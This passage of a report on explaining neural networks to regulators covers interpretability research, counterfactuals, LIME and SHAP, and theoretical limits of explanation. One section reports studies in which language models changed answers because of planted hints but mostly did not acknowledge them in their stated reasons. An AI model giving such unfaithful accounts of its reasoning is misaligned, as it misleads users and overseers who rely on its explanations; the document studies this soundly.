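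Someone who knows nothing about this mechanism can still prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. A shorter proof relies on the network's structure. Take the sequence 10, 50, 20, 12, whose largest number is 50 and whose last is 12. Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right on this sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which have the same largest and last numbers and use at most one other number from the original. The proof therefore has to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the discovery that attention depends on the size of the numbers. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume that group has the worst possible effect.

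| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The last figure means that the explanation leaves too much open for the proof to rule out errors on 30 per cent of inputs, not that the networks get those inputs wrong. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short ones guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the simple description more closely, so a low guarantee can show that an explanation is less faithful than it looks. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

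This approach appeals to supervisors because a computer can check the proof, so they don't have to take the analyst's word for it. However, it needs a precise statement of what the network should do, such as "changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision." A statement like "the bank lends responsibly" is too vague.

The method also ran into a problem that may affect every attempt to explain large networks. It arose in small transformers with a single layer, whereas large language models have dozens. These transformers multiply several tables of weights together, and each table is close to the simple version in the explanation but doesn't match it exactly. If the proof replaces each table with its simple version, it must allow for the differences combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to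 guarantee anything useful. Multiplying out the tables in full avoids this but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up.

### Reading large language models

Nobody has decompiled a commercial language model, but researchers have traced parts of what such models do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic used attribution graphs to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team replaced the model's neurons with more readable units, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For one prompt at a time, it drew a graph of which units influenced which others on the way to the answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the team replaced these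 with units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The Anthropic team found its attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. It said that even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph is also a local explanation, covering a single prompt, and the model may use different mechanisms on the next one.

Graphs of this kind, like sparse autoencoders, describe a substitute for the model that loses part of the original. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4. When they fed its reconstruction back into the model, the predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. There is also no natural number of units to look for. Bricken and colleagues studied 4,096 in detail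 but also trained an autoencoder with 32 times as many. They found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

The method assumes that a direction inside the network stands for one concept, and this assumption has also been challenged. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. If the direction had one meaning, applying it more strongly should have produced more of the same behaviour. The experiment shows that a label for a direction can be right at one strength and wrong at another. It does not show how often directions change their meaning on their own, because Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect.

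Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing most neurons to stay inactive, but many neurons still responded to unrelated things, even when only one was active at a time. They explain this with a toy case. A text contains one of four equally common signals, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one signal, the model predicts that signal's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two signals, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two signals, even though nothing forces the model to pack internal features together.

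OpenAI researchers had more success with small language models trained so that almost all the weights are zero, which leaves each neuron connected to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). On simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to perform equally well, so for now they are unlikely to replace large commercial models.

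### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire opened the debate in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. He examines Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and separates each neuron's positive and negative activity into two halves, which he calls poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

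Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-designed models. He also thinks that many neurons only appear to mix unrelated things. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata cautions that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the analyst includes.

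Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and contributes "John" to the output both times. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure does not count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

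Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoders because they are part of the model itself, so using them avoids the information lost in converting the model's activity into an autoencoder's units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits through them directly. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons.

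In Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted the activity that its description predicted. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

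The remaining 27 per cent is small for one neuron, but if an analyst replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once, the errors might build up from layer to layer and become serious. The errors might also cancel out, though Gross and colleagues found that an analyst has to understand why they cancel before relying on it.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would not explain the network. The fraud network's two neurons can be described perfectly, one as "the number of foreign addresses" and the other as "both addresses are foreign". The network subtracts twice the second from the first, so it checks orders with exactly one foreign address. If it subtracted the second only once, it would check orders with at least one foreign address. Both networks would have the same neurons with the same descriptions, but only the second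 network would check orders with two foreign addresses.

With two neurons, the reader only has to look at one more line. In a large language model, far more neurons matter at any moment. Tigges and colleagues reported that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in the parts of the model they tested raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

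Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take more than three days and would cover only one token. The figures also imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which makes nearly 900 billion possible pairs. Most pairs probably have no important joint effect, but readable descriptions of the neurons do not show which ones do. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B held for a model of this size, between about 50,000 and 100,000 poles would still have no explanation.

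Such models are therefore far from meeting a requirement to explain the whole model exactly. If a supervisor would accept an approximation, an account based on neurons has a clear advantage over a decision tree fitted to the outputs, because the analyst can test it by changing the network. If switching a neuron off has no effect, a claim about what that neuron does is usually wrong. But the results depend on which inputs the analyst uses, and the tests may never reveal a mechanism that matters for a few unusual applicants.

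Non-specialists must also be able to understand the explanation. A schoolchild can understand the gist of how the network studied by Nanda and colleagues works, "it adds on a clock face". But the evidence for it consists of wave patterns in tables of weights, and a compliance officer or a judge would need an expert to confirm it. That may be acceptable, since courts rely on experts for many things. However, the 2026 studies mostly produce long catalogues of small findings, and nobody has shown how to condense such a catalogue into a few sentences that remain true of the whole model.

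Partial readings can still help a supervisor with a narrower question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden in the model. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Anyone who knows exactly what to look for may therefore do better with a tool built for that purpose.

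Two leading research teams have moved away from the goal of complete understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey attributes the change to urgency and does not say that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata thinks the prospects are far better than he had feared.

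A bank's credit network may have a few hundred neurons rather than a million, so it is closer in size to the network that adds on a circle. But Nanda and colleagues knew what their network computed before they examined its parts, and they could recognise the mathematics they found there. Nobody knows in advance what formula, if any, describes who repays a loan, and a network trained on past borrowers may have learned hundreds of small regularities that no single idea connects.

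## The view that explanation should concern single decisions and test results

Some people think lawmakers should ask for reasons for single decisions and evidence of how well a model performs, instead of an explanation of the whole model. Even if researchers could list every regularity in a bank's credit network, most of the list would be useless to an applicant the bank had refused, because only a few entries would bear on that case. A supervisor might not need the list either, if tests showed that the network treats applicants properly. People who take this view don't claim that a large network can meet a whole-model requirement.

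### Explanations centred on the model or on the person

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) distinguish model-centred from subject-centred explanations. A model-centred explanation gives everyone the same information: the purpose and type of the model, its training data, its error rates, the checks its developers ran, and a simplified account of its logic. A bank can supply most of this for a network that nobody understands. Only the account of the logic is difficult to provide, and Edwards and Veale accept that it will be incomplete.

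A subject-centred explanation starts from one person's data. It can answer questions such as these:

- What change in my data would have changed the decision?
- Which cases in the training data are most like mine?
- What kinds of people received the same treatment?
- How often is the model wrong about people like me?

Edwards and Veale expect explanations of single decisions to be more useful to the person affected than explanations of the whole model, because they only have to cover inputs similar to that person's.

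Edwards and Veale also show where this approach becomes unsatisfactory. In a simplified diagram with two inputs, one refused applicant mainly needs to increase one of them. Another is in a small pocket of refusals and could escape by raising or lowering either input. They admit that this applicant will probably wonder why the model has such a pocket at all, which is a question about the model.

### Counterfactuals, with a loan as the example

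In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose leaving the model's workings out of the explanation. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can check whether the lender had the right income, or try to earn more, without knowing anything about the model.

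To find such a statement, a computer keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the altered data x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the real data x and the altered data. λ determines how much missing the target score counts, and the computer keeps raising it until the network's score is close enough to the target.

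In the two-unit loan network from the start of the report, the applicant with €75,000 and one year in the job needs a score of zero. Three years in the job would achieve that, as would an income of €125,000, or €100,000 with two years in the job. To find the smallest change, Wachter and colleagues divide each one by the typical spread of that variable among all applicants. If the typical spreads are €20,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the two extra years count as 1 and the extra €50,000 counts as 2.5, so the bank would tell the applicant about employment. If they are €50,000 and one year, the extra income is the smaller change, so the bank would tell the applicant about income instead, though both explanations are true of the network.

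A poor measure of distance can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. With an unscaled distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4 for the network to predict an average first-year grade, although grade averages normally stop at about 4. With the rescaled distance, the same student needed only a higher test score, 34.9 instead of 18.3.

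The method also showed that the network used race. The nearest counterfactuals for the two black students in the sample changed their race to white and raised their test scores, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that, although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the result depended on race, one that leaves it unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

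Counterfactuals reveal little about how the model reached its decision. Suppose a second lender ignores income and lends to anyone with at least three years in the job. Both lenders could truthfully tell the applicant on €75,000 that three years' employment would have secured the loan. The applicant would not learn that only one of them considers income. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, which would help here, but the lender still chooses which ones to send.

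### LIME, SHAP and why they disagree

Other local methods estimate how much each input variable contributed to a decision. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, relies on the fact that a small piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. At x = 3, the curve y = x² has a height of 9, and the straight line that touches it there rises by 6 for each unit of x. At x = 3.1, the curve is at 9.61 and the line at 9.6, a difference of 0.01. The difference is 1 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6. It equals the square of the distance from x = 3, so it shrinks quickly as x approaches 3.

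LIME runs the network on cases similar to the one being explained and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the closest cases most. The weights in the formula are the explanation. Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in such methods between accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of cases for which the formula holds.

The size of that area can change the explanation. Suppose the two-unit network scores an applicant who earns €75,000 and has six years in the job. If the analyst compares this person with applicants who have five to seven years, employment gets a weight of zero, because the score stops rising after five years. If the comparison runs from zero to 12 years and counts every year equally, the best-fitting line gives employment a weight of about 0.18 per year. One analyst would report that employment made no difference, and another that it helped.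 Wachter and colleagues found in their tests that simple local models gave widely varying estimates of importance even with only one input variable.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies the Shapley value, which SAGE uses for a whole model, to a single prediction. It replaces the values of a reference case with the applicant's own and divides the resulting change in the score among the inputs. Suppose an applicant earns €100,000 and has four years in the job, for a score of 1. The result depends on the reference case:

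| Reference applicant | Reference score | Credit to income | Credit to employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25,000, no time in the job | −1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| €25,000, three years in the job | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, raising income first adds nothing, and the four years of employment then add 2. In the other order, employment adds 0.5 and income adds 1.5. Income therefore averages 0.75 and employment 1.25. With the other reference applicant, income is three times as important as employment. In practice, the software usually averages over many reference cases, which somebody has to choose.

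These figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things. An applicant who receives only one of them cannot know that different settings would have changed the order of the reasons. A lender that wants to emphasise income over employment can choose settings that do so.

A dishonest lender can go further and hide discrimination from LIME and common versions of SHAP. These methods run the network on invented cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. The lender could add a component that recognises such cases and applies a harmless rule to them, while the network continues to judge real applicants by race. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that this trick works against both methods. Invented cases helped the auditor in the earlier example of the lender that refused everyone over 60, but here they let the lender detect the audit. Testing with realistic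 cases makes the trick harder.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked specialists in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to judge explanations of this kind. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant in a case where a model had refused a customer credit. The model was a random forest, but the explanation methods work the same way on a neural network.

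Every participant saw a global SHAP chart, which averages each input's contributions over many customers, and two of three local explanations. The three were a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals generated by DiCE, and a pair of rules generated by LORE, one explaining the refusal and one showing how to reverse it. Participants judged each explanation twice, once for a customer whom the bank had rightly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had misjudged. Their answers did not differ noticeably between the two cases.

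The experts found the global chart insufficient for the customer because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One also suspected it was misleading about the effect of moving money from savings to a current account. The experts considered the local explanations incomplete or too hard to understand. Several found the local SHAP chart confusing, and opinions on the LORE rules varied widely. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

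In the questionnaire, most experts preferred local explanations to the global one. Two interviewees wanted both, and one suggested "global before and local afterwards". State and colleagues conclude that it is preferable to combine the two, together with a plain text giving the reasons for the decision. Nine participants, and only four opinions on LORE, are too few to establish what lawyers in general think. But their responses count against the idea that a local explanation is enough merely because it concerns the right person.

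### Reasons written by language models

A language model can easily write plain text, including reasons for its own answers. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), such reasons are faithful only if the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through them. A model may instead get the answer directly from the question and write reasons that had no effect on the answer.

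Researchers commonly test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a statement that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account would mention that. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

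In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and these rates depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same answers produced results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

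Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working notes these models write before answering, but in only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. A bank's customer would normally see only the answer.

Language models are also poor at producing counterfactuals about themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs. With so few inputs, the researchers could run each model on every combination and find the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the inputs far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, described the largest house the data allowed in 46 per cent of cases. When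 asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and the share of income counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average.

The search method of Wachter and colleagues avoids this problem because it runs the model on the altered data. A bank could check a language model's suggestion the same way. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single check is not conclusive.

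A model's written reasons are still informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that, across 18 leading models, these reasons improved predictions of the model's other answers by 11 to 37 per cent on a normalised scale. They helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading. This is compatible with the results on hints, since a model can describe its usual criteria fairly well and still leave out the influence that decided a particular case.

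### Performance in place of understanding

The other half of this view is that tests can justify using a model nobody understands, and the best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although it is still uncertain why it does so. Treatments based on plausible explanations, by contrast, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

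On this argument, if a network detects a disease more reliably than any readable model, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss cases it could have treated. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that several authors have called the preference for interpretability a possible "lethal prejudice". *Against Interpretability* (2020) also questions the demand, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for it. A hospital worried about missed diagnoses, for instance, could instead measure how many the network misses.

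The comparison with medicine also sets a demanding standard. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions after trials on patients. By analogy, developers should test a network on data from varied hospitals and in trials that compare it with current practice. A hospital should then use the network only for the exact task tested, and should keep checking it afterwards.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate network doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters when it undermines good joint decisions by clinicians and machines, or when it undermines confidence that a model will work in new settings. A model can do well on tests and still fail in new settings. For example, if the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are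 basketballs, a network can learn to label every orange object a basketball and still get every test photograph from that collection right.

Credit decisions are harder to test than diagnoses. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out the people most likely to demand an explanation, unless, as an experiment, it lends to some applicants it would normally refuse.

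Tests also often miss rare defects. If a defect affects one case in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A network with many inputs has too many possible cases to test them all. Explaining single decisions takes longer than running tests, so it can't cover the remaining cases either. Only a mathematical proof could cover them all.

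### Which purposes this serves

A counterfactual is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, provided that the lender has checked it against the network and still uses the same network when the applicant returns. An applicant who suspects a mistake in the data can use a list of the most influential inputs to see where to look, even if different methods would rank them differently. Neither helps much in proving discrimination, which usually shows only in a comparison with other people.

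A supervisor can make that comparison without explaining anything. To check whether the bank treats men and women with identical incomes and careers alike, the supervisor can reverse the recorded sex in 100,000 past applications, run the network again and count the decisions that change. This test would miss a proxy for sex, such as the women's colleges in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, so the supervisor also has to compare results between groups. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

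Edwards and Veale doubt that explanations should be the main remedy, because people harmed by an algorithm often want the harm undone. In a well-known case against Google, a Spanish man wanted the company to remove a link to an old report about his debts, and showed no interest in why the link ranked so highly. Edwards and Veale also fear that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information they can't use. They have more hope for other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased, impact assessments and certification. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they add judicial review and public collections of models for outsiders to examine.

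Staff who work with a model have different needs. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, considers local explanations essential for effective human oversight and asks the EU for guidance on them. It also warns that explanations can make users complacent. A loan officer who sees a list of reasons beside every refusal may stop questioning the refusals.

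Explaining single decisions and reporting test results do not serve every purpose. A safety assessor who has to rule out rare defects cannot do so with any number of explained decisions or passed tests. An applicant who asks why the bank should consider length of employment at all needs a justification of the rule, and the bank cannot justify a rule it doesn't know its network has learned. If a law requires the model itself to be understandable, a bank cannot comply by submitting test results, however good they are.

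## Whether a short and correct explanation of a whole network can exist

A supervisor may want an explanation of a bank's credit network that is correct for every possible applicant and short enough for a person to read. The bank could fail to supply one because none exists, or because one exists but nobody can find it. Researchers have proved theorems about both possibilities.

### The shortest exact description

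*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures both models and explanations by their description length. The description length of a model, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the same output as the model for every input. The choice of general-purpose programming language makes little difference, because anyone can convert a program from one such language to another by adding a translator whose length does not depend on the program.

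Rao treats an explanation as a surrogate model that people can understand. The complexity gap theorem says that if the explanation has a significantly smaller description length than the model, the two give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the explanation has a smaller description length than the model but agrees with it on every input.
2. The shortest program for the explanation then also computes the model.
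3. The model therefore has a description as short as the explanation's, which contradicts the first step.

A fully correct explanation of a model must be at least as long as the shortest program for it. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can understand and negligible error all at once. If nothing limits what developers build, the shortest programs for some models will be too long for anyone to understand, and any explanation of those models that is short enough to understand will be wrong somewhere.

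### How much goes wrong

The gap theorem guarantees only one wrong output, but the conclusion about regulators requires the error to be more than negligible. Rao asserts that the error becomes that large as the gap in length grows, but does not prove it. The proof also measures error by the worst case, so for yes-or-no decisions, an explanation that is wrong about one applicant gets the same error score as one that is wrong about every applicant.

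The gap can grow very large while the error stays small. Suppose a credit network has 30 yes/no inputs, which can form about 1.07 billion combinations. It follows a one-line rule for all but 1,000 randomly chosen combinations, where it does the opposite. Almost any such list of exceptions takes about 21,000 bits to specify, so an exact explanation is long, but the one-line rule is wrong for fewer than one combination in a million. With a million random exceptions, the list takes about 11.5 million bits, over 500 times as many, and the rule is still wrong for fewer than one combination in a thousand.

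These errors have no simple pattern. If the network contradicted the explanation for every nurse in one town, the bank could add a clause about those nurses and the explanation would be exact again. Errors without a simple pattern can still fall mostly on one group, for example by affecting a random half of all pensioners, so a supervisor cannot assume that they are harmless.

The theorem also does not determine the length of the shortest program for a given network. The network's weights are one description of it, but a far shorter one may exist. No method can calculate the length of the shortest description for every model, so a bank that has failed to find a short equivalent has not shown that none exists.

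A counting argument suggests that most conceivable models have no short description. Twenty yes/no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible yes/no models. There are fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so all but a tiny fraction of these models need more than a million bits. Small networks are exceptions. A network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units has 441 weights and constants, which take 14,112 bits at 32 bits each. These numbers and a short program for running the network describe it in far fewer than a million bits. For a network with billions of weights, listing the weights would take billions of bits, so this reasoning doesn't show that a short description exists.

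Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the difficulty of the task instead of the complexity of the model. Apart from a constant and some small terms, they prove that:

prediction loss + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ description length of the right output, given the input

The prediction loss is low if the AI gives the right output a high probability. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate these probabilities and give short codes to the likely outputs. The explanation and the right output's code together describe that output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the output's shortest description. If the right outputs are complicated and the AI predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful, and that researchers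 should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem applies to systems that write text or generate images, but it places almost no limit on how short an explanation of a credit network can be. The right output for a credit network is "yes" or "no", which takes one bit to write down however complicated the applicant's circumstances are. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore tiny, so even a very short explanation satisfies it. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can calculate their measure of complexity in practice, and that they have no result for explanations that are slightly unfaithful.

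For approximate explanations, Rao gives an upper limit on the length needed if a model's output changes only gradually. Such an explanation can divide the range of each input into ten slices and list one output for each resulting box. Two inputs give 100 boxes, and 20 inputs give 100 billion billion. Real data may need far fewer boxes than the number of inputs suggests. If ten underlying quantities largely determine all 1,000 inputs of a model, the number of boxes depends on those ten quantities. That is still ten billion boxes, but a better description may be much shorter. For example, a model that gives everyone the same score would need just as many boxes, although a single number describes it.

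### Odd or even

How long an explanation has to be depends heavily on the language it uses. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs, coded as ones and zeros, and has to say whether the number of ones is odd. Let s be the sum of the inputs. Twenty hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(s), h₂ = ReLU(s − 1), …, h₂₀ = ReLU(s − 19)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ + … − 2h₂₀

The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, rises to 1 again at s = 3, and so on. It is 1 for odd sums and 0 for even ones. With two inputs and two hidden units, this is the online shop's fraud network.

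Suppose a supervisor asks for a decision tree in which each question concerns one input. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so every path through the tree must include all 20 inputs, and each combination of inputs needs its own leaf. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches may rejoin, can give the same answers with 39 questions in total, because all that matters after each question is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

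| Form of the exact description | Length |
|---|---|
| Decision tree with one input per question | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Decision diagram | 39 questions |
| List of linear formulas, one per linear region | 21 formulas |
| ReLU network | 20 hidden units |
| English | "Say yes if an odd number of the inputs are ones" |

Allowing the tree to be approximate does not help. If a branch stops before testing every input, half of the cases that reach its leaf are odd and half are even, so the tree's answer is right for only half of them. A tree with 1,000 leaves can agree with the network on at most 50.05 per cent of the combinations. A supervisor who accepted only such trees would conclude that nobody can explain the network, even though the English sentence explains it simply. Rao's point that the choice of language hardly matters does not apply here, because a tree of single-input questions is not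 a general-purpose language.

A short description can also fail to explain anything. "Encrypt the application with this key and lend if the last digit of the result is even" is exact and brief, but nobody could predict from it who will get a loan. Suzuki and Wang therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The sentence about odd numbers works because readers already know what an odd number is. There may be no such concept for what a credit network has learned, or there may be one that is very hard to find.

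### The difficulty of finding explanations

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a co-NP-complete problem, one counterexample is enough to answer "no", but to answer "yes" the computer has to rule out every possible counterexample. Neither type is tractable if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

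*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used this classification to test the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than other models. It considered models with yes/no inputs and outputs, and questions about single decisions. One question is how few inputs have to change to reverse the decision (the smallest counterfactual). Another is what the smallest sufficient reason is, meaning the smallest set of inputs whose values settle the decision whatever the other inputs are. For an applicant on €20,000, income alone is a sufficient reason for a refusal, because the two-unit loan network refuses everyone at that income. For the applicant on €75,000 with one year in the job, only income and employment together are sufficient.

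Finding the smallest counterfactual and finding the smallest sufficient reason are both tractable for linear models. For decision diagrams, finding the smallest counterfactual is still tractable, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest counterfactual is NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. If another unproved conjecture is true, depth adds to the difficulty, and smallest counterfactuals are harder to find for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with six.

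These results support the common belief, but not on every question. If an analyst fixes some inputs and asks how many combinations of the others lead to a loan, the problem is in the same complexity class for linear models as for networks, and is tractable only for decision diagrams. Barceló and colleagues stress that their comparison depends on the question, concerns the worst case and does not measure human understanding.

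### The inputs a model ever uses

A supervisor is more interested in the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, therefore define a global sufficient reason, a set of inputs that is a sufficient reason for every possible case. Once someone knows the values of these inputs, the others never affect the decision. In symbols, a set S is a global sufficient reason for the model f if

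f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for all possible cases x and z

The left-hand side is the model's decision on a case that takes the inputs in S from x and the rest from z. The loan network's only global sufficient reason is income and employment together.

The table compares how hard five tasks are for a single decision and for the whole model. An input is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if removing it from any sufficient reason leaves that reason sufficient. Computer scientists believe that the classes Σ₂ and Π₂ are harder than NP and co-NP, and that #P, a class of counting problems, is harder still. Unless a task is tractable, it is among the hardest in the class shown.

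| Task | Decision diagram, one decision | Decision diagram, whole model | Linear model, one decision | Linear model, whole model | Network, one decision | Network, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | tractable | tractable | tractable | co-NP | co-NP | co-NP |
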